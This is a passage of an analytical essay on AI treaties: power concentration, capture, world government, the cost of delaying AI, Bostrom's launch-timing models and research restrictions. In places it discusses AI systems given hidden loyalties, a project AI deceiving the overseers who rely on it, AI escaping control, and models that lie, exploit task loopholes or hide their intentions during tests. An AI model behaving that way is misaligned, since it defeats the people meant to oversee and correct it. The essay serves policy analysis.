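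Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They could use it to hack military drones, build weapons in secret, or outmanoeuvre their opponents in elections and the courts. They might not need to control much of the army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have weaker AI.

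Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high but does not quantify it. All of the risk depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and much of it also depends on armies and ministries handing over work to such AI. Established democracies are now protected by soldiers who refuse to join coups and expect one another to refuse. A country that kept people in charge of its weapons would keep much of that protection.

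### What each kind of treaty would change

A ban like MIRI's would do most to prevent exclusive access, because nobody could lawfully build the strongest systems. It would do less to prevent models from being made loyal to a small group, because existing models would remain available and governments could still use them to replace civil servants. Davidson and his colleagues note that almost any additional training could make a model act against its original rules, so someone could probably train a model to be loyal to them while staying well under the draft's limit on further training.

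A ban would also raise the reward for cheating. If a government hid a successful project while its competitors stopped, it alone would have the world's strongest AI.

Plan A tries to prevent hidden loyalties by making companies publish how they train their models. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared this to food labels, which let people check the ingredients instead of trusting the manufacturer. If training methods were published, people could find out whether a president had secretly ordered that the AIs obey him in a constitutional crisis. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agrees that publication would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But the employee thinks governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors. Kokotajlo would be happy with auditors, though he worries that companies or governments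 might corrupt them.

Publication would not stop a leader from openly staffing the government with obedient AI. Kokotajlo said that even full transparency would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He also wants governments to ban superhumanly persuasive AI and to pay citizens a dividend so that they keep some economic power after losing their jobs.

A slowdown that exempted governments would be much more dangerous than Plan A as written. Defence ministries would have an obvious reason to ask for an exemption, and could cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five nuclear powers as a precedent. If officials could exceed the capability limit in a classified laboratory while companies could not, the treaty would give officials exclusive access to AIs above the limit. Plan A contains a mild version of this problem. Its regulators want the AIs that the public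 uses to be bad at AI research, which helps prevent an intelligence explosion but means that only insiders have AIs that are good at AI research. Davidson and his colleagues recommend giving auditors as well as employees access to those AIs, because auditors would need them to find hidden loyalties.

A joint project puts the strongest systems in one place. Outsiders would know too little about its methods to audit it, and no rival would have equally good AI to monitor its systems. Armies and ministries would all depend on the same supplier, so AI with a hidden loyalty to a small group could end up in all of them. But a single project could also spend more on safety, protect its models better from theft and remove the pressure to race. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and then requiring oversight by legislators, courts and, ideally, allied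 countries.

### Using the treaty's powers at home

A treaty that requires permits for training gives somebody the power to refuse them. A president who controlled the licensing agency could approve projects by friendly companies and delay everyone else's. MIRI's draft requires approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, which would make it harder for a president to get a friendly company's dangerous project approved. But it would not help a company whose harmless project the American inspector had refused, because the Chinese inspector could not overrule the refusal.

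The US government can already put heavy pressure on AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others, while the US military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. A company can lose customers because of such a designation, but refusing it a training permit could stop it from developing new models.

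A president might also be able to take over AI development without a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government control the supply of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could in effect ban advanced training outside its own project by buying up the necessary computing power. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed. A treaty that Congress had written into law might settle the dispute in the president's favour.

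Some critics think this is reason enough to reject Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes one of them, the writer Ramez Naam, who wants power to remain divided among private actors and governments. Naam says the plan's proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. thezvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a future in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. That reply is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence soon. Naam thinks runaway AI improvement is improbable, and if so, he is right that the permits would create a danger and prevent very little.

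China would have little reason to care whether training permits went mainly to the president's supporters, so American courts, legislators and journalists would have to guard against favouritism. One adviser whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise Plan A warned that a deal imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate their power at home, and that it would be sturdier if it grew out of existing domestic regulation. If domestic regulation came first, legislators could limit the licensing agency's powers before a president could present them as an international obligation.

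### Joint rule by the United States and China

Capture means control of a treaty body, or of its enforcement powers, by those it was meant to restrain. Under MIRI's November draft, the council would be captured from the start, because its only initial members would be the two countries with the leading AI industries.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese governments acting together would therefore control about 90%. They could also decide who got new chips, and might use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. A country that needed chips for its hospitals and banks would find it hard to refuse if they demanded a trade concession or a military base in return.

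According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries under Plan A would be observers who do not really vote, and would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Including them is not strictly necessary, according to the post, since no other country can do much with AI.

Rivalry between the two powers would protect other countries to some extent, because a government under pressure from one could appeal to the other. But rivals can still agree to keep everyone else out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War.

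Smaller countries would not be safe without a treaty either. Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that people in Britain, India or Russia should be terrified of an American victory in the present race, because no other country would have comparable AI. Some American developers want their country to win. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that lead, but the concern about repression is reasonable. Joint rule would give the Chinese government a veto, which might protect other countries from an American dictator but would also block measures to protect political freedom.

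The design of the off switches would make a large difference. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says in comments reproduced by thezvi that some ways of pausing AI concentrate power far more than others. Under Plan A's mutual destruction, any of a few governments could shut down AI for everyone, including itself. A government that could cut off only its opponents would have much more power over them. The remote off switches that MIRI's draft permits would not require the council to disable its own members' chips too. Plan A is better in this respect, although its protected reserves of chips mean that the two sides would not suffer equally.

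The treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would make it harder for the United States and China to rule jointly, because they would need six more votes on its fifteen-member council. This requirement might also make them less willing to sign.

### A joint project that becomes a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might even turn into a world government without anyone having decided that it should. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

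The argument begins with who controls the AI. If researchers can make AGI follow instructions reliably, somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows, most obviously the project's governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. The board might choose to hand power back, for example by sharing the models, but nobody could force it to.

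A small group could use the treaty to seize power only if AI progress were very fast, continued for a long time and needed little help from outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. Slower progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene.

They also think a private company's project is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and could take it over. No higher authority could take over a government-run project, though foreign countries might threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment unless they got copies of the models. A joint project run by several governments, even one designed to prevent a race, would be harder still for outsiders to restrain, because the group would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

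MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless think that the prospect of an accidental world government makes a joint project more attractive, because the other governments in the project could resist if one country's leader became a dictator. They prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country, partly because the United States would probably never join the latter. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31%.

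They also argue that avoiding autocracy matters far more than including everyone. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This argument depends on the coalition's citizens being able to control what their governments did inside the project. If nine leaders made the decisions in secret, the number of people with any influence would be much closer to nine than to 100 million.

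#### MacAskill's comparison and his draft treaty

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies with regulated private companies, a US-only project and a global project led by the United Nations. He tentatively prefers the coalition. He thinks it is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian, because each member would fear the others and demand checks and balances. He is least sure that it is better than well-regulated private development, which might concentrate power less and avoid a slow international bureaucracy. He has become more hesitant since first writing the comparison, because he now thinks that the jump to superintelligence may be smaller and that ordinary commercial pressure may solve alignment.

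His model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the organisation approved, a limit 1,000 times higher than MIRI's. Votes would depend on shares of ownership:

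| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members and companies | 23% | Countries only |

With 52% of the shares, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values it may have, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all eight other founders together would have just enough, at 67%. But companies' shares carry no votes. If only voting shares count toward the total, and at least 22% of all shares are non-voting, the United States' 52% would be at least two-thirds of the votes, and it could make major decisions alone too.

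In MacAskill's summary of the plan, six of the nine founders must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty text at the end of his article leaves out this safeguard. It would let America's partners block a change to the AI's values, and without it they might be little more than investors.

The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the models, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. Suppose each of the eight other founders had an independent 30% chance of noticing an American power grab and stopping it in time. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But if they all relied on the project's own AI for information, and that AI had a hidden loyalty, it could deceive all eight at once. The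 chance that at least one would succeed might then be close to 30% or lower. The founders would need a way to monitor the project without relying on its AI. MacAskill thinks that the United States might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its data centres. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Other proposals would leave even more power with Washington. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out the largest training runs. Countries without an approved system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. The import ban would keep rivals from building dangerous models, but it would also benefit the countries running the leading project, which might be tempted to make approval difficult.

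If the United States acted alone, the checks would have to be domestic. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Staff could report concerns anonymously, and either staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also prepare for a power grab from within. The board would be most useful if the president could neither dismiss its members at will nor withhold the information they need to understand the project.

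### Caplan and Bostrom on global control

People worried about world government long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case for this concern in his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian governments had not lasted partly because leaders like Stalin and Mao were followed by others less committed to their methods. Freer countries also put pressure on these governments, because their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better, and because governments that fell behind economically had trouble competing.

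If a world government became totalitarian, its citizens would have nowhere to flee and no better example to look to, and its leaders could tolerate stagnation because no rival would overtake them. Caplan's estimates of this risk, which he acknowledged were guesses, depended heavily on whether the world kept more than one country. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand at 5%. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the world came under one government.

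The MIRI draft and Plan A would not change the number of countries. Governments would keep their own armies, taxes and police, and citizens could still compare one country with another. Caplan's argument is therefore only a weak objection to a treaty that limits training, but it is a strong objection to a joint project that gains overwhelming power, because other countries might then be independent only in name. AI could also weaken the limits on tyranny within a country by giving its ruler staff that never refuse an order.

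Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that too little global control might be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Among billions of people, somebody would have used one, and punishing them afterwards would not have helped.

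Bostrom concluded that a world with such a technology would need very effective preventive policing, to stop people before they act, and a way to enforce cooperation between countries. To show how far this might have to go, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers intervene when somebody seems to be building a weapon. He estimated that it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He did not recommend building it. He said his argument was one reason for creating such powers, and that people would have to weigh it against other reasons, including the danger that a despot would take them over. He also warned that having such a system ready would create a risk even if nobody intended to use it.

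His distinction between policing individuals and enforcing agreements among countries is useful for judging an AI treaty. As long as superintelligence requires a huge data centre, governments need to restrain only one another and a few companies. Bostrom's argument for global policing applies only if somebody could build superintelligence on a handful of chips. Caplan's fear is most justified in that case, because whoever ran the policing could monitor everybody.

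### Whether those in charge would choose a worse version

After Plan A's release, a critic argued in an online exchange with Kokotajlo that good design cannot prevent a power grab. The critic's reasoning was that any plan that limits the risks of AI while protecting ordinary people has a nearly identical version that also gives more power to those who carry it out. The governments and companies in charge would find it rational to choose that version. For example, they could keep Plan A's inspections but drop its privacy promise to consumers.

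The critic also doubted that having several powerful parties would protect everyone else, since they could negotiate among themselves and leave the public out. He thought voters might in theory insist on a better version but was very pessimistic that they would. He believed only a complete shutdown of AI development could avoid concentrating power.

Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. He expects published research to help those democracies survive. Another participant doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, arguing that China would not accept a system in which they could outvote it. Kokotajlo agreed that AI tends to concentrate power and that this tendency will be very hard to resist.

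Kokotajlo also argues that the race would concentrate power more than a treaty would. He told 80,000 Hours that a secret race would probably leave a few companies, perhaps all in one country, in control of vast numbers of superintelligent AIs. That country would have a strong reason to destroy its competitors before they caught up. At home, a president and a chief executive might fight over who commanded the AIs, and the winner could become a dictator. Kokotajlo says Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the other plans his group considered, with the possible exception of a shutdown, but he does not promise that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

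This is a good answer to anyone who treats all concentrations of power as equally bad. It is a less complete defence of Plan A, because the race should be compared with the version of the plan that governments would adopt. If that version lacked privacy or published research, it might still be better than a race, but by a smaller margin than the version Kokotajlo describes.

But the critic's argument is too sweeping. Legislators could always write laws to give themselves more power, but often they do not, because they need votes from people who would lose out or because they fear how their opponents would use that power. Even an ambitious president has some reason to limit presidential control of AI, since somebody else will hold the office later. The argument is strongest against promises that protect only the public, such as promises of privacy, and weaker against those that rival governments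 would want to enforce, such as promises to publish research.

A shutdown could be misused in nearly the same way. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could agree to exempt their own state laboratories and keep enforcing the limits against everyone else.

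## Whether the treaty would suppress beneficial science

A treaty could hold back useful research even if nobody abused its powers. It would delay stronger AI and any cures that depend on it. It would also make some research illegal, and some scientists would abandon lawful projects because they could not tell whether the rules allowed them. An exemption could keep drug-discovery projects legal, but it would not provide cures that depend on prohibited AI, and cautious university lawyers might still object to exempt projects.

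### What MIRI's draft would forbid and allow

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using today's AI, and scientists could still build specialised systems for fields such as materials science and climate modelling. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope to do almost no damage to other sciences, but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad.

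The training limits could affect biology. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute that learned from the DNA of a wide range of organisms, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter. That is more than twice the draft treaty's limit. Scientists could keep using Evo 2 but would need an exemption to train a successor of the same size.

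Science would lose more from the limits on general-purpose models. Mathematicians and biologists now get original results from the same kind of model that writes emails and software, and the draft treaty would stop companies from training much better ones. An exemption for medical technology would help little, because a model that is far better at every science is close to what the ban is meant to prevent.

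Officials could also restrict research outside machine learning if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. One of the drafters' examples is connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, which neuroscientists use to study how healthy and diseased brains work. The limits on chip design would hold back more efficient chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide but would also reduce the electricity that permitted uses consume.

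The treaty's technical agency would answer researchers' questions about what the treaty restricted, but Article VIII sets no deadline for the answers. The agency would also revise the definitions as circumstances changed, so a laboratory planning a five-year project would have to consider that the rules might change in the second year. The drafters cite the fines and prison terms in America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for the treaty's penalties.

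Even careful officials would stop a lot of harmless work. If 100 of 10,000 AI projects were dangerous and officials judged 95% of each kind correctly, they would stop 95 dangerous projects and 495 harmless ones. Scientists who knew these odds might never apply for approval, and nobody would have a record of the work they gave up.

### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 30% of those deaths, an invented figure. Delaying it by a year would then cost about 19 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, that equals the expected deaths from a rise of 0.23 percentage points in the risk of killing everyone:

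0.3 × 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.23%

A treaty that delays AI by a year therefore has to cut the risk by more than 0.23 percentage points to save lives overall. Longer delays need proportionally larger cuts:

| Length of delay | Cut needed if AI would prevent 30% of deaths | Cut needed if AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.23 points | 0.76 points |
| 5 years | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |
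| 10 years | 2.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 30 years | 6.8 points | 23 points |

Under the 30% assumption, someone who puts the risk without a treaty at 10% could accept a delay of up to 44 years if the treaty removed the risk entirely. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the same treaty would be worth a delay of at most about four years.

If a treaty delays the development of new medicines by a year, the world eventually misses a full year of their benefits, even though medicines already take years to pass trials and reach patients. The loss would be smaller if permitted AI or ordinary medical research found the same cures. For example, if a year's delay would otherwise lead to 19 million deaths and specialised drug-discovery systems could prevent half of them, the delay would lead to about 9 million.

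The calculation also counts every death equally, although most people who die are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left, people would lose only as many years of life from a year's delay as from a 0.06-point rise in the risk. But the calculation leaves out pain, disability and poverty, which better AI might relieve.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

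Delay would do far more harm if superintelligence would end ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and eventually dying of the disease. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years.

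His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If launching has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic version lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk by a fixed proportion, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is

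t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
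|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

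Launching at the optimal time under the model can still be extremely dangerous. Rearranging the formula gives the remaining risk at that time, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch would have about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

The results also change sharply with the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately.

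In Bostrom's later models, safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI system to study, then slows as researchers run out of easy problems. The best plan in these models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This supports a late pause like Plan A's much better than an early ban like MIRI's. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

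All these models count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, including those whom living people care about. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

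Suppose that human survival would allow another 100 billion people to be born, roughly 750 years of births at the present rate, and that each of them matters as much as somebody alive now. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay then falls from 0.23 percentage points to about 0.017. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made human survival more likely.

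One reader of Bostrom's new paper pointed out that its simplest model gives the same score to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom intends the model to show only the effect on average life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. That is a fair defence, but it means the 97% figure should carry little weight in a decision about a treaty.

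### Whether safety researchers could use the time

A delay is worth its cost only if people use it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses this in a simple model. During a pause, people stop taking the risks that come with each new advance, but they remain exposed to danger from the AI they already have. If that exposure starts at w a year and falls at a rate m as researchers learn, a pause of length δ adds

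w(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

to the cumulative danger. Suppose w is 1% and the pause lasts five years. If m is 0.5, the pause adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk, which better safety methods may later repay. If researchers learn nothing, it adds about 5 points and brings no benefit afterwards.

Belrose also argued that the pauses proposed in 2023 would make alignment research worse, because researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. Belrose thought developers could already align such models fairly well, so there was little left to learn from them. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They produced theories and small experiments that, in Belrose's view, helped very little and may have misled the field.

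Belrose also argued that research on safety and research on capabilities are almost inseparable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved and much more useful. This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft, because officials could reasonably classify the next such method as an improvement in general-purpose training and restrict it. The draft allows exemptions for safety testing, but somebody who invents a new way to make models safer will usually need to train models with it.

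The objection that a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study is somewhat less convincing than it was in 2023, because they would now have models far stronger than GPT-4. Scher and colleagues also note that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, so researchers would still have plenty to work on. They expect much harder problems to appear in more capable systems, but think humanity might not survive a failure in one of those systems.

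Halting AI development now would deprive researchers of their best evidence if the next few generations of AI are safe enough to study. But one of those generations might be able to escape control, and building it to study it could cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which generation that would be. A slowdown would let researchers keep learning from new systems, but they would have to stop before building one that could escape control.

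### Whether a temporary pause would end

A pause might also last much longer than intended. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. His main example was Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made it part of a permanent phase-out. He added that governments can stop a technology without banning it. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990.

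The German case is less clear than it looks, because the moratorium partly restored an old policy. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. Still, Merkel's government had promised that the moratorium would last three months, and the reactors it shut down never reopened.

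Barnett acknowledges that other moratoria have ended. Biologists suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them after agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. The genetic engineers had a clear way to resume work because they could match the security of the laboratory to the danger of the experiment. Barnett doubts that AI will offer anything similar. An AI might hide its intentions during tests, so if governments demanded proof of safety, developers might be unable to supply it for decades. The risk of releasing an overhang would give governments another reason to extend an AI pause.

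Bostrom suggests that a pause could continue even if everyone wanted superintelligence to be built eventually. Leaders might decide each year to delay the launch a little longer, and each new group of leaders could make the same choice if its members were healthy enough to benefit from waiting. Competition would normally end such a delay, but a single international body with broad control over timing would have no competitors.

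Even a modest chance of an indefinite pause can matter more than the planned delay. If a five-year treaty has a 30% chance of lasting 50 years, the expected delay is 18.5 years. If advanced AI would prevent 30% of deaths, the treaty would then have to cut the risk by 4.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 1.1 points if it were certain to end after five years.

Barnett's warning applies most directly to treaties that supporters present as short. MIRI's draft has no end date, so no signatory could be surprised by a long halt. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer a long halt that leaders can shorten. With an expiry date, leaders would have to justify an extension, but the date would also create new risks.

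### What earlier restrictions did to research

Scher and colleagues cite atomic secrecy and export controls on cryptography as precedents for the limits they propose on AI research. Both show that governments can restrict research, but also that doing so has drawbacks.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel was secret by default, even if a private scientist had discovered it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb three years later, with help from spies. Early research on fusion power was also secret, so American, British and Soviet scientists worked separately on similar problems until their governments declassified it in 1958. In 1969 British physicists took their own instruments to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet machine, the tokamak, had reached the high temperatures its designers reported. Laboratories elsewhere soon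 began building tokamaks. Openness made that check possible, although nobody can say by how many years the earlier secrecy had delayed the research.

In a 2019 study, the economist Daniel Gross examined about 11,000 patent applications that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. Companies that received secrecy orders moved their inventive work into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, although the government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also held back later inventions and commercial use. A treaty that restricted AI research for a few years might likewise affect which fields scientists worked in long after it ended.

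The cryptography controls did more harm to ordinary users. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a military export, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days using about 120 computers. Many websites still supported the weak versions in 2015, when security researchers showed that attackers could exploit them. The controls also didn't stop programmers in other countries from writing strong encryption themselves. Limits on research into AI algorithms would have the same problem unless nearly every country enforced them.

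Drug treaties give the clearest warning that scientists can abandon research even when a treaty allows it. The UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 put LSD and similar drugs in its strictest category but allowed authorised scientists to study them. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors had published more than 1,000 papers on treating patients with psychedelics. Clinical research then almost stopped until the 1990s, partly because scientists needed special licences, secure storage and a lawful supplier, and few funders wanted to be involved. In 2018 American regulators designated psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, a "breakthrough therapy" for depression that other treatments had not relieved, meaning that early evidence suggested a substantial improvement over existing treatments.

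The drug treaty was only one cause of the decline in LSD research. American regulators had required more rigorous drug trials since 1962, and the main manufacturer of LSD had stopped supplying it in 1965. National drug laws and public hostility also discouraged researchers. But the treaty's exemption for science did not prevent the decline. Medical AI could suffer in the same way if a permitted project needed approval from one office, computing time in a monitored data centre and a funder willing to risk a scandal.

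Officials who are blamed only for approving something dangerous have a strong incentive to refuse doubtful applications. MIRI could reduce the danger to harmless research by amending its draft treaty to give researchers binding answers within a fixed time and protect anyone who relies on them in good faith. The treaty could also require the agency to publish how many harmless projects it has delayed.

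### Limiting fewer capabilities

A treaty could also be narrower. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, while speeding up helpful ones. Governments could award prizes for helpful systems, build them jointly, or promise in advance to pay a certain amount for access to AI that meets a set standard. Forethought particularly wants more "artificial wisdom", AI that would help people cope with rapid change.

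Selective limits would avoid much of the harm of a blanket ban, but the same model may have both permitted and forbidden capabilities. A model that is good at mathematics and programming will probably be good at AI research too. Developers could train it to refuse such research, but users often find ways around a model's refusals. Inspectors could watch for forbidden uses, but they would have to look at what people ask the model to do. Selective limits are therefore easiest to apply to specialised systems, such as one that predicts how a drug will bind to a protein, and MIRI's draft already allows many of those.

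Plan A would let general-purpose AI keep improving for years. Expert-level AI would arrive well before superintelligence and bring many of the benefits with it. Even if every medical benefit had to wait out the ten-year delay to superintelligence in *AI 2040*, and AI would prevent 30% of deaths, the plan would have to cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points to justify the delay. 80,000 Hours describes economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33, with governments limiting growth to one doubling a year.

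Those growth figures come from a scenario, and real negotiators might set tighter caps. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the limit on robots would slow growth significantly and that permits would cost more than the planners assume. The permit revenue would help pay for a dividend to citizens, so a high price would not be a loss in itself. Society would lose whatever the unbuilt robots could have done, including laboratory work.

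Even a complete freeze would leave room for discoveries, because people are still learning to use the AI they have. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI frozen at its present capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. MIRI's ban would therefore sacrifice less than the phrase "halting AI" suggests. Plan A, though, would probably hold back medicine much less than the ban would. Expert-level AI could design drugs faster than doctors could test them on volunteers, so patients would often be waiting for clinical trials rather than for better AI.

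## Whether the treaty would make rule by executives permanent

A treaty could legally shift power from parliaments to presidents. In an executive-led institution, presidents, ministers and their officials create and run the body, with little say for legislatures, courts or the public. If such an institution became very hard to change, it could outlast the danger that justified it, which is called lock-in. There is good evidence that international agreements favour executives, but the evidence that these arrangements become permanent is more mixed.

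### Why negotiations favour presidents and ministers

In *Why the European Community Strengthens the State* (1994), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that international cooperation gives national leaders an advantage over their parliaments. Leaders choose which subjects to negotiate, control much of what legislators learn about the talks, and can present the result as a deal that nobody at home can change. A legislator who dislikes one clause can then block it only by rejecting the whole agreement and taking the blame.

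An AI treaty would add to these advantages. Intelligence agencies, which report to the executive, would supply much of the evidence about hidden data centres. Negotiators would discuss weaknesses in chips and models that they could not safely publish. Governments would presumably appoint the members of MIRI's Executive Council. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the research limits for thirty days before any legislature had discussed the change.

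Some secrecy is reasonable because negotiators find it hard to make concessions in public. Secrecy does more harm after they have agreed on a text, because legislators then need to know what they are accepting.

Legislatures' power over treaties varies by country. The British government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can vote to delay ratification, but ministers do not have to arrange a vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls the committee.

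### How the United States makes agreements

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Presidents make most international agreements in other ways. The political scientist Loch Johnson counted the binding agreements from 1946 to 1972:

| Type | Vote in Congress | Share of binding agreements | Example from any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 6.2% | Chemical Weapons Convention |
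| Congressional-executive agreement | Majority in both houses, before or after the talks | 88.3% | 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles |
| Sole executive agreement | None | 5.5% | 1981 accords that freed American hostages in Iran |
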